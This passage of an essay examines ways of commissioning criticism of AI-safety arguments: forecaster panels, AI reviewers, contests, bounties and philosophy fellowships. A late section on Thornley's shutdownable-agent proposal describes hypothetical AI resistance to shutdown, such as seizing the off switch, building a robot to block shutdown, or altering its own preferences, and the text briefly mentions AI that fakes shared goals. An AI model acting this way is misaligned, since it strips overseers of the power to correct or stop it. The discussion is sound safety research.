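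Carlsmith also made some small changes to the public spreadsheet of individual forecasts after talking to Good Judgment. For example, he averaged two sets of answers that one forecaster had given under different definitions, and replaced several of another forecaster's figures that did not match the written review. He disclosed the changes and had good reasons for them. But it would have been better for Good Judgment to make them, since the author of an argument should not edit his critics' numbers.

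On the whole, Carlsmith's response was fair. He published reviewers' estimates that were far below his own, linked to the reviews so that readers could judge them, and explained why he disagreed. The panel barely changed his mind, but that doesn't make the commission a failure, because other people can use the reviews. It does suggest that a commissioner should decide in advance whose mind the reviews are meant to change.

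### AI systems as reviewers

A panel of 21 superforecasters is expensive, and AI may soon offer a cheaper substitute. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of forecasting. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, disputed part of the report after finding that no forecaster on the test, human or AI, reliably beat the market prices it was given. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* objects that a fair comparison needs humans and AI to answer the same questions at the same time. The company sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. In any case, scores on questions that have already resolved are weak evidence of anyone's skill at predicting 2070.

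In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (May 2026) tested how well AI systems criticize scientific papers. They gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro the pre-review versions of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Each system could read the supplementary files and computer code, search the web and make up to five criticisms of each paper. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the AI systems and the journals' own reviewers, judging whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

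| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI systems made more mistakes than the best human reviewers, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the best humans on the combined measure is too large to attribute to chance. The team also built an automated test that scores an AI system on how many of its criticisms are good and how many of the good human criticisms it also makes. Newer versions are not always better reviewers. On the test's combined score, Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2.

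About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms matched nothing a human had raised, and 82% of those were correct. The scientists particularly valued the AI reviewers' checks of statistics and code. One admitted to not regularly reading the code behind a paper because it takes too long. But the AI reviewers tended to repeat one another, so three of them provide less variety than three people. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each from another, and found that both made the same point in 21% of the AI pairs and about 3% of the human pairs.

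The most common complaint was that the AI systems lacked knowledge of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for omitting details needed to reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keeps those details internally and does not expect authors to publish them. An unconventional idea has few norms of its own, so an AI reviewer would probably apply those of a neighbouring field. MIRI had a similar complaint about the professors who reviewed its papers in 2016.

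The study cannot show how often an AI reviewer would approve an unsound idea, because it included only papers that a *Nature* journal had accepted. Kim and colleagues also relied on scientists from each paper's subfield to judge which criticisms were good. Even these specialists agreed on how much a criticism mattered only 60% of the time when two of them rated it. Nobody could assemble a comparable group for most unconventional ideas.

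AI reviewers are still likely to be useful for finding problems that don't depend on specialist judgement, such as unclear terms. An AI review might have raised the question of what counts as a permanent loss of power before 12 people put probabilities on it. A commissioner could use AI to fix such problems first and save the human reviewers' time for the premises they are likely to disagree on.

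Using an AI reviewer doesn't remove the commissioner's influence. The prospect of a second contract doesn't affect an AI system's review, but the commissioner still chooses the model and writes its instructions. The commissioner can also rerun the review at almost no cost until it produces a favorable result. Outsiders can rule this out only if the commissioner publishes the instructions and the result of every run.

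## Inviting criticism from anyone: prizes, bounties and paid public evaluation

A hand-picked panel can include only people the commissioner thought to ask. Publicly offering to pay for good criticism lets an organization reach critics it has never heard of. The organization still influences the result, but much of that influence comes later, when someone decides which criticism to pay for.

| Form | Who takes part | Who judges the criticism | Payment | What the sponsor must do afterwards |
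|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | Anyone who meets the rules | A panel the sponsor chooses | A purse divided among the best entries | Nothing beyond paying the winners |
| Bounty | Anyone who finds a fault | Usually the people under criticism | A set amount for each fault they accept | Admit the fault |
| Paid public evaluation | Experts whom a manager recruits | The manager, who can award bonuses | A fee for each report, whatever its verdict | Publish the report |

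Prizes and bounties pay only for success, so most critics work for nothing. This favours people who already care about the subject and would probably have written something anyway.

### The 2022 criticism contest

Many people in AI safety belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In June 2022, *Announcing a contest* (Lizka, finm and jtm, 2022) invited criticism of the movement's ideas and organizations, in any form from fact-checking to philosophy. The organizers planned to award $100,000 and ended up awarding $120,000 to 31 of the 341 entries.

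The judges cast nearly 800 votes, or little more than two per entry. The organizers gave no judge a veto, because requiring unanimous approval would have favoured uncontroversial entries. Several judges had ties to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which one winning entry criticized, and judges with such conflicts stepped aside. One judge, who read 170 entries, found dozens of new points but thought most critics repeated one another, sometimes with arguments from 2011.

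The size of a prize was a poor guide to how much the criticism mattered in practice. Alex Bates, a relative outsider to the movement, won the largest award, $25,000, for two posts. He rebuilt GiveWell's model for comparing charities and criticized it for not analysing the uncertainty in its figures. The judges admitted that GiveWell's recommendations might not need to change as a result. Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant won only $1,000 for arguing that GiveWell had neglected how the benefits of deworming programmes fade over time. GiveWell agreed that this made deworming less cost-effective, and said that an earlier correction would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants.

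The main AI entry was by Jennifer Lin, who won $20,000 for reviewing Ajeya Cotra's widely used forecast of when AI would transform the world. Cotra had estimated the computing power this would take by comparing it to quantities in biology. In one comparison, she reasoned that a computer able to do as much computation as evolution used to produce intelligence should be able to find an intelligent algorithm too. Lin objected that this works only if researchers can specify a set of algorithms that contains a suitable one and that a computer could search efficiently, which nobody knows how to do. The judges' main reservation was that Lin did little to help people who had to make decisions before anyone resolved the problem.

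Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who often writes about AI, criticized the contest itself. In *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, he praised the organizers for paying for public criticism at all, but asked readers to consider which kinds of criticism the announcement signalled would and would not be rewarded. He also listed 21 assumptions he thought the movement made without stating them. The judges gave him $1,000, although many disagreed with him and all had a conflict of interest.

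The results give his suspicion some support. Of the ten largest awards, only two, at $5,000 each, went to criticism of the movement as a whole. The judges often marked entries down for vague recommendations, and they thought one of these two winners, an essay by Michael Nielsen, was weaker because it offered no alternative to effective altruism. A preference for practical suggestions favours critics who accept most of what the sponsor believes, because someone who thinks an organization's basic assumptions are wrong may have nothing useful to recommend to it. Nielsen's essay described a related habit, which he called "EA judo", of answering valid criticism by saying that it only makes effective altruism stronger.

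One essay that won nothing argued that the movement's reliance on very rich donors, especially the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave its members a reason to adopt views that suited those donors. A judge later recommended it. In November 2022, weeks after the organizers announced the winners, Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX collapsed. The essay had not predicted the collapse, so the judges' decision does not prove they were biased. But a movement's members have most reason to undervalue criticism of its funders, so an outside judge might have ranked the essay higher.

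The organizers did two things that other sponsors could copy. They gave an unplanned $1,000 to someone who had posted a strong reply to David Thorstad's winning entry. They also awarded a prize to Nuño Sempere for a private critique he had sent directly to the organization concerned, and encouraged him to publish it if the organization had not addressed its main claims within 12 months.

### The AI Worldviews Contest

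The collapse of FTX ended the Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's foundation, which had been offering much larger prizes for essays that changed its views on AI. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy launched a replacement with $225,000 in prizes, partly so that people who had started essays for the earlier competition would still publish them (Open Philanthropy 2023). Entrants had to address either the probability that somebody would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 or the probability that, if AGI arrived by 2070, losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe.

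The judges were Open Philanthropy employees. Open Philanthropy kept their names secret so that entrants could not write for a particular person's beliefs, but it published the range of their estimates, which was about 10% to 45% for the chance of AGI by 2043 and about 5% to 50% for the chance of catastrophe. Two-thirds of the marks were for changing a judge's beliefs, and the rest were for clarifying the concepts.

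Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries and six winners. One of the two $50,000 first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that long-term interest rates would be higher if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within 30 years, because they would have less reason to save. They concluded that either the markets are wrong or AGI is not that close. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for arguing that human evolution gives no reason to expect an AI's abilities to leap suddenly beyond its developers' control.

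David Wheaton and Zach Freitas-Groff each won $37,500. Wheaton put the default chance that an AI would pretend to share its developers' goals below 1%, and Freitas-Groff used comparable categories of events to estimate the risk of an AI takeover. Michael Cohen and Bates won the two third prizes of $25,000 each, Cohen for arguing that an AI trained to imitate people would probably be safe, and Bates for his argument about multiplying uncertain probabilities.

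A funder of AI safety had therefore paid six times for arguments that the danger was smaller or further away than it thought. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint that sponsors reward only criticism they like. But the judges seem to have been interested mainly in arguments for less concern, not more. Marius Hobbhahn's entry, which argued that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra's method suggested, won nothing. Given how fast AI has advanced since, Open Philanthropy had at least as much to learn from arguments for shorter timelines.

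Schukraft wrote that he could imagine "a different panel of judges reasonably selecting a different set of winners". A sponsor could measure how much the results depend on the judges by having two panels choose winners separately and publishing both lists. If the lists had few winners in common, readers would know not to judge an argument by whether it won a prize.

The contest seems to have changed Open Philanthropy's own views only a little. When a reader asked how much they had changed, Schukraft replied in the comments under Open Philanthropy's announcement that the organization had no single view, and that even among the judges he would not interpret the winning entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". Readers then asked whether any entry had changed an individual judge's estimate, and which arguments had changed it. The announcement had covered neither point, although changing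 judges' beliefs was the main criterion. Open Philanthropy could easily have answered by asking each judge for a probability before and after reading each finalist, and publishing the average changes without names.

Without that information, readers could not tell which parts of the winning essays the judges believed. Some took the choice of winners as a sign that Open Philanthropy was becoming less worried about AI. Others thought the judges had rewarded weak arguments. One reader pointed out that the prospect of AGI might make investors more eager to save and invest, which would lower interest rates instead of raising them. Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal of the same essay and said he regretted not entering it in the contest. A sponsor could avoid this by reserving part of the prize money for the best reply to each winner.

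Open Philanthropy gave its largest award, $75,000, outside the contest, to the Forecasting Research Institute for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Schukraft called the tournament the best recent challenge to the funder's views on AI. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament, but it had since recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute. So by Open Philanthropy's own account, none of the contest's 135 entries challenged its views better than work from an organization it already supported.

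The prize money was also about equal to that year's contract for the superforecasters. Anyone could compare the superforecasters' answers with Carlsmith's, premise by premise. The contest produced new arguments but no common format for comparing them. A contest may work better for an organization that does not know what it has overlooked, while a panel is more useful for finding out where people disagree about an argument the organization has already written down.

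### Bounties on the AI 2027 forecasts

In April 2025 a new nonprofit called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. Its authors included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who had both reviewed Carlsmith's report. Hundreds of people had commented on drafts, and the authors then offered to pay for further criticism. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists payments of $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds about an important forecast enough that they would have written a substantially different scenario, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

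AI Futures Project also invited critics to bet against it. Its round-up of early reactions to *AI 2027* lists two bets, both with outside judges. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not become a "superhuman coder" by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit stood to win $100 or lose $800 on whether the scenario would prove less accurate than one Kokotajlo had written in 2021. But bets take years to settle, and most of the offers depended on whether AI progress would explode in 2027 or 2028.

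Much of the most detailed criticism concerned the model behind the forecast of a superhuman coder. One version of the model extrapolates AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. The authors gave about a 45% probability to accelerating growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

Peter Johnson, who examined the model's code, pointed out how much its results depend on this assumption. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 3.6 and the third 3.24. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the starting point hardly matters. To reach a target of 2,048 hours, roughly a working year, an AI that starts with a time horizon of one hour needs 11 doublings, which take about 27 months. One that starts at just under a second, about 4,000 times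 further behind, needs 23 doublings, which take about 36 months. It reaches the target only nine months later, compared with four years later if every doubling took four months.

According to the round-up, Johnson complained that in the model even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. The authors conceded that they had modelled the acceleration in a "quick-and-dirty way" and should have made its influence clearer. They still thought acceleration was a real possibility, and said they had relied more on a second version of the model that was less sensitive to it.

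In June 2025 a blogger known as titotal published a longer critique, after letting Lifland check it for factual errors. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that a graph they had shared on social media misrepresented the model's typical forecast, that they should drop one of their arguments for accelerating growth, and that two parts of the model were inconsistent. They announced a $500 bounty for these points. They rejected the main criticisms and at first wrote that the critique would not significantly change their overall estimate of when superhuman coders would arrive. Lifland later added that the resulting corrections might change it significantly.

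According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, fixing the problems that titotal and Johnson had found moved one version's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's assumptions. Lifland wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* (2026) that his own median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of the corrections. AI Futures Project still disagreed with most of titotal's criticisms.

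The episode shows the main weakness of a bounty, which is that the people being criticized decide how serious the criticism is. Lifland and Kokotajlo at first underestimated the effect of fixing their own mistakes. But they had published their code and reasoning and kept a record of their changing forecasts, so outsiders could see this for themselves. The payment was probably too small to motivate anyone to write a long critique. It was more valuable as a public admission that the critic had found a problem.

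In December 2025 the team replaced the model with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. titotal had also criticized how the old model handled these speed-ups, but the team had not studied that part of the critique when it first replied, so it is hard to say how much the critique contributed to the change.

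The scenario has held up better than the model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters estimated that AI was advancing about 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. The critics were right about several of the model's faults, but a flawed argument can have a roughly correct conclusion. Bounties reward people for finding faults, so a sponsor that wants to know whether its conclusion is true also needs independent forecasts, or bets like Basch's.

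### The Unjournal's paid evaluations

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research and publishes their reports. It is less open than a contest because a manager chooses the evaluators, usually from a pool that anyone can apply to join. Anyone can also suggest research for evaluation.

The process starts when a team of specialists selects research that could matter for global priorities. A manager then contacts the researchers, according to The Unjournal's *Evaluation manager process*. Some work needs their permission, while other work goes through a "direct evaluation" track. The manager usually recruits two evaluators with relevant expertise and suggests issues for them to consider. The researchers can also suggest areas of focus.

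Evaluators write a detailed report, which they may sign or leave anonymous. They also score the work on qualities such as its methods, relevance and clarity, and state how uncertain they are about each score. According to The Unjournal's *For research authors*, they then predict what tier of journal will publish the work and say what tier it deserves. A gap between the two can show that an evaluator expects journals to misjudge the work.

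All evaluators receive a fee, and the manager rates their reports for bonuses. The Unjournal's *Evaluation ('refereeing')* argues that paying people can reduce conflicts of interest, because those who volunteer to review unpaid are more likely to have some other reason for wanting to influence the verdict. This argument is worth weighing against the evidence on sponsorship bias, but it applies only if the fee does not depend on a favourable report.

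Before publication, the researchers have two weeks to respond, and the evaluators can adjust their reports. The manager may add a summary of where everyone agrees and disagrees. The Unjournal then publishes the evaluations, the ratings and the response together, with permanent identifiers so that other researchers can cite them. It says the process takes seven to ten weeks, compared with two years or more at a traditional journal.

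Researchers can reply to an evaluation but normally cannot keep it private, so they have little chance to collect several and publish only the best. But because their permission is required, those who expect a bad evaluation can refuse to take part. Two evaluators are also very few, given how much the two outside reviewers of MIRI's online-learning paper disagreed.

The Unjournal's ratings would need some changes to suit unconventional ideas. It asks evaluators which tier of journal a paper deserves, which means little if no journal covers the paper's subject. A sponsor could keep the rest of the procedure and instead ask evaluators how likely each main premise is to be true and what evidence would change their answer.

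## Paying academics to make an idea precise

Evaluators can't judge how likely an argument's premises are until someone has written them down. Nobody had done this for many ideas in AI safety, so funders have paid academics, especially philosophers, to do it. The work also tests the idea, because anyone who turns an informal argument into definitions and numbered steps has to decide what each word means and check that each step follows. The argument may hold up, need repair, or turn out to rest on an assumption its supporters hadn't noticed they were making.

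An organization can hire an academic as a co-author, pay for a fellowship in which academics choose questions within a subject, or open a programme to proposals from anyone. A co-author shares the credit for the idea, so has the least reason to conclude that it fails. A fellow receives the same stipend whatever the conclusion, but the organization chooses the fellows and decides what counts as relevant. An open programme can attract people the organization has never met, though the organization still decides which of them to pay.

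### The exploitation argument

People in AI safety have long argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would have to maximize expected utility. Expected utility is an average weighted by probability. If a fair coin pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails, the bet is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3 on average. Expected utility theory replaces the pounds with numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome, and the agent picks the option with the highest average.

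According to the argument, an agent that does not maximize expected utility can be led through a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. Proponents conclude that a very capable AI would maximize expected utility, because it would not let that happen. They usually add that such an agent is likely to gather resources and resist being switched off.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) examined the theorems that supporters often cited as proof of the first step and found that none proved it. The best known is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions.

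| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent |
| Transitivity | An agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z |
| Independence | An agent that prefers X to Y still does when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead |
| Continuity | If Y falls between X and Z, some gamble on X and Z is better than Y and another is worse |

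The theorem has nothing to do with exploitation. Some of the other theorems do, but they either concern only the agent's beliefs or assume completeness from the start. Supporters therefore need a separate argument, called a money-pump argument, to show that breaking each condition leads to losses. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defines this as an argument that an otherwise rational agent who breaks the condition would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

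The money pump for completeness works as follows. Suppose an agent owns a Fabergé egg and a dollar bill. It prefers having both to having the egg alone, but has no preference between either of these options and a long-lost wedding album. Someone offers the album in exchange for the egg and the dollar, and the agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer what it has. The same person then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album, and the agent may accept again for the same reason. If it makes both trades, it has lost a dollar for nothing.

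No utility function fits these preferences. If the album were worth exactly as much as both A and A-minus, A and A-minus would be worth the same, but the agent prefers A. The agent is therefore not indifferent between the egg and the album. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will switch for one extra dollar, but an extra dollar may not settle a choice between an egg and an album. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

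Thornley replies that the agent can follow a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. It doesn't have to act against its preferences to do this, because it never preferred the egg to the album.

He also proves that the policy never conflicts with the agent's preferences, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. It would not have reached this choice if both were worse than A. If B is worse than A, the policy tells it to take C. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C, but then C would also be worse than A, and the agent would not have reached this choice.

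The gap matters for the other conditions too, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Gustafsson was arguing about what rationality requires, and some philosophers consider it irrational to let past options affect a present choice. But an AI could follow the policy even if doing so is irrational, which matters to anyone predicting the AI's behaviour.

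One commenter thought Thornley was wrong to say that no such theorems exist, and offered a small theorem as a counterexample. It showed that an agent immune to money pumps cannot be willing to pay to move from one situation to a second, pay again to move to a third, and then return to the first for nothing. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than the original claim. By the end, the two agreed on the mathematics and disagreed only about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or had left out a condition for brevity. Making the argument precise was useful because anyone who still wants to use it now knows that they have to explain why an AI's preferences would be complete.

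A more substantial objection is that an agent following Thornley's policy looks from the outside much like one with complete preferences. After trading the egg and the dollar for the album, it refuses the egg alone, just as it would if it valued the album and its original property equally. The objection holds for a single series of trades. But the same agent might accept the egg for the album if it had never been offered the dollar as well, so an observer could distinguish it from an agent with complete preferences by comparing its choices after different trading histories.

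### Bales's three premises

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, restated the whole argument as three premises and rejected all of them. The premises are that an exploitation argument supports each of the four conditions, that advanced AI will avoid being exploitable, and that knowing an AI maximizes expected utility would help people predict what it does.

Nobody has an exploitation argument for continuity. An agent that breaks this condition might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a 1% chance or a 0.001% chance. That may be odd, but the agent avoids some risk each time it pays, so it isn't guaranteed to lose. Bales suspected that the argument for completeness does work for his purpose, which was to model an AI's behaviour rather than how it actually makes decisions. He and Thornley therefore both thought the overall argument failed,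 but at different steps.

Bales also doubted that AI developers would remove every weakness of this kind. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce exploitable preferences, yet they seem to manage despite fierce competition. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. To pump money from an AI, someone would have to know its preferences and be able to offer exactly the right trades. Lying to it would be easier, and would also work on a perfect maximizer of expected utility. Making every choice consistent with every other also takes computing power that the AI could use for something else.

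The comparison with boards is only suggestive, since nobody can redesign a board as freely as a company can retrain an AI. Bales's objection to the last premise is harder to answer. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. It seems to have wasted threepence, but an observer can say that it wanted a banana most at noon, a carrot most at one o'clock and an apple most at two, and so maximized its utility perfectly. With enough freedom to choose the utility function, an observer can describe any behaviour this way, so nobody can predict what an agent will do from the claim that it will maximize expected utility.

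Bales thought a weaker argument could survive: pressure to be competent may push AI systems towards behaving roughly like expected-utility maximizers, especially where someone is likely to exploit them. To predict anything useful from this, people would also have to learn something about what those systems want, perhaps by studying how developers train them. The original argument was attractive because it seemed to make such knowledge unnecessary. Its failure doesn't show that advanced AI would be safe, since an AI could pursue dangerous goals for reasons unrelated to money pumps.

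### From a missing assumption to a proposal for safe shutdown

Two theorems, one by Soares and colleagues and one by Thornley, show that under seemingly innocent conditions, an agent will rarely be neutral about when people switch it off. If the agent is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one, any small improvement to the long one makes the agent prefer it, and the agent may then resist shutdown. But both theorems assume completeness, so Thornley suggested that developers might avoid the problem by training an agent to have a preferential gap.

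Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls each possible life of an agent a trajectory and measures its length by when shutdown occurs. His condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), requires the agent to have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between any two of different lengths. He uses "preference" to mean only that the agent reliably chooses one option over the other. When it has no preference, it chooses at random.

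Thornley argues that this would not make the agent resist shutdown at random, because a competent agent is never certain when shutdown will come. Whether or not it resists, it gives every possible length some probability. It is therefore choosing between gambles that cover the same lengths, and it can have preferences between them.

He next argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes when it has no preference among them. Someone who has no preference among five ice cream flavours, and is about to get one by spinning a wheel, won't bribe the shop to make pistachio more likely. He applies this to trajectories to get a property he calls neutrality. A neutral agent chooses one option over another if it is at least as good for every possible time of shutdown and better for at least one, regardless of how the two options affect the probability of each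 time.

In Thornley's example, the agent cares only about making paperclips.

| Option | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer of expected paperclips resists, because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it allows shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options one shutdown time at a time. It allows shutdown, because doing so gives it one more paperclip at either time. Thornley proves that a neutral agent never resists when resisting would leave it with less at each shutdown time. He thinks resisting almost always would, since it takes time or energy that could have gone into making paperclips.

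The agent also has to be useful. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent adds up an option's utility across the possible shutdown times and ignores how likely the option makes each one. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now, or $3 later if it is still running. Taking the dollar gives $1 whether shutdown is early or late, for a total of 2. Waiting gives nothing if shutdown is early and $3 if it is late, for a total of 3, so the agent waits. Developers can set how much weight each shutdown time gets.

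The main objection is that such an agent would be reckless. Thornley imagines one that can either work, which earns its user $1 and carries a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal, which earns $2 and carries a 99% chance. If it avoids early shutdown, it earns another $100. Working is worth $100 on average and stealing only $3, but the agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late. He replies that people can switch the agent off and retrain it to dislike stealing. That is a good answer when the damage is small, but a much weaker one if nobody can undo the reckless act.

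His proof also leaves out some kinds of resistance. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the off switch because the site is convenient. Thornley proposes having several ways to switch the agent off. An agent might also resist because surviving the attempt would be evidence that it is powerful and can expect to make many more paperclips. He argues that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist only feebly.

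An agent might also act before it learns whether it will be able to earn a lot in its final period. It could build a robot that prevents shutdown only if the news is good, which would raise the average earnings in the cases where it survives. Thornley concedes that a neutral agent would do this if it took no resources. He expects such preparations to take significant resources, and thinks the agent would choose the method that needs the fewest, which would probably be easy for people to spot. Whether he is right depends on what future systems can do with few resources, which a proof can't settle.

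The exploitation argument also applies here. Neutral agents violate the independence condition, and Gustafsson has a money pump that exploits agents that do so. An agent might therefore change its own preferences to protect itself. Thornley acknowledges the problem and gives much the same reply, that the change would be difficult, take a lot of resources and probably be visible.

The proofs don't show that anyone can train such agents. Thornley and his co-authors trained simple agents by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and found that the method worked well. This shows that agents can be trained to meet the condition, but not that it would hold in an AI that can plan, copy itself and deceive people. The proofs are still valuable because anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a particular condition, or argue that the agent could often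 resist shutdown without giving anything up.

### Who paid the critics

Thornley wrote his 2023 critique as a fellow of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, with money that came largely from Open Philanthropy. By 2025 he was at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, which published his shutdown proposal as a working paper. Bales worked there too, and Open Philanthropy had also supported the institute. *[Linkpost] Will AI avoid exploitation?* introduced Bales's article as the first from a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. The issue's editors were Dan Hendrycks, the founder of CAIS, and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, one of its fellows.

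People worried about AI had paid for, or helped to publish, two attacks on one of the standard arguments for worrying. A critic beholden to the sponsors would have been less likely to write them, which makes them more credible. But the sponsors had little to lose, because CAIS had not invented the exploitation argument and could drop it without changing its conclusion that AI is dangerous. The fellows also had a reason to be critical that did not depend on CAIS, since philosophers build careers on finding faults in famous arguments.

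Thornley's stake in the question has changed since 2023. His shutdown proposal works only if an agent can keep incomplete preferences without being exploited, as he had argued when he was a critic. Readers can check his public proofs without trusting him, but they now have more reason to seek outside opinions on the parts of his argument that are not proofs.

### A co-author and a referee for functional decision theory

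MIRI's functional decision theory had a critical referee and a sympathetic academic co-author, Ben Levinstein, the philosopher who later reviewed Carlsmith's report. According to MIRI's list of publications, he and Soares presented *Cheating Death in Damascus* at the Formal Epistemology Workshop before *The Journal of Philosophy* published it in 2020. The list doesn't show whether MIRI paid him. Even without a fee, a co-author gains when readers think well of the idea, so Levinstein's support is not independent scrutiny.

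The title refers to an old puzzle in which Death has predicted which of two cities a traveller will be in and is waiting there. Whichever city the traveller settles on, the other looks safer, so causal decision theory gives unstable advice. Philosophers already considered this a real problem, so a proposed solution could interest them even if AI did not. A co-author from the field can help find such a problem. Publication shows that editors at a leading journal thought the theory deserved discussion, though not that it is right. That recognition is what MIRI needed if philosophers were ignoring the theory.

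Schwarz, by contrast, refereed the longer paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a journal. MIRI did not commission his report and had no say in choosing him. MIRI had known for years about the gap he pointed out, which concerned "counterpossible" reasoning, or reasoning from a supposition that cannot be true. Its list includes a 2015 paper on the subject by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*.

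The theory therefore needs repair, and Schwarz's contribution was to judge how much the gap mattered. Supporters of an idea find this hard to judge because they already know roughly which answers the theory is supposed to give. A commissioner could get such a judgement earlier by giving someone outside the project the written definitions and a few problems to solve with them.

The co-author's paper is in *The Journal of Philosophy*, where anyone can cite it, whereas the referee's criticism is public only because Schwarz chose to publish it. MIRI's list still gives the longer paper only as a preprint. An organization that pays for a sympathetic co-author could correct some of this imbalance by also paying for a critical reply and listing it alongside the paper.

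### The philosophy fellowship

The Center for AI Safety wanted philosophers because, in its words, the field's concepts were still "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined". *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered doctoral students and recent graduates $60,000 each, plus student fees and help with housing, to work on such problems from January to August 2023.

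Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a workshop, and prizes at a machine learning conference. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) dates the award to February 2023. Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* reports 18 original papers, workshops, and the special issue. Even if the whole grant had gone to the fellowship, each paper would have cost about $80,000.

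The organizers asked fellows to "critique and build on" existing work, but they also had some control over the topics. The fellowship was full-time, and Oliver Zhang wrote in the discussion under the announcement that fellows could continue their own research during working hours if it was "aligned with the sort of work we're excited to see". A philosopher who thought the whole subject a distraction would probably not have applied, or would have had trouble getting in.

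Within those limits, fellows reached conclusions that were awkward for the field. J. Dmitri Gallow examined instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all seek things like power and resources. Nick Bostrom had used it to argue that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* begins by distinguishing what is useful from what is worth pursuing, which people often conflate. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but most don't try to become one because the attempt would demand too much and probably fail. Similarly, power might be useful to an AI without being worth pursuing.

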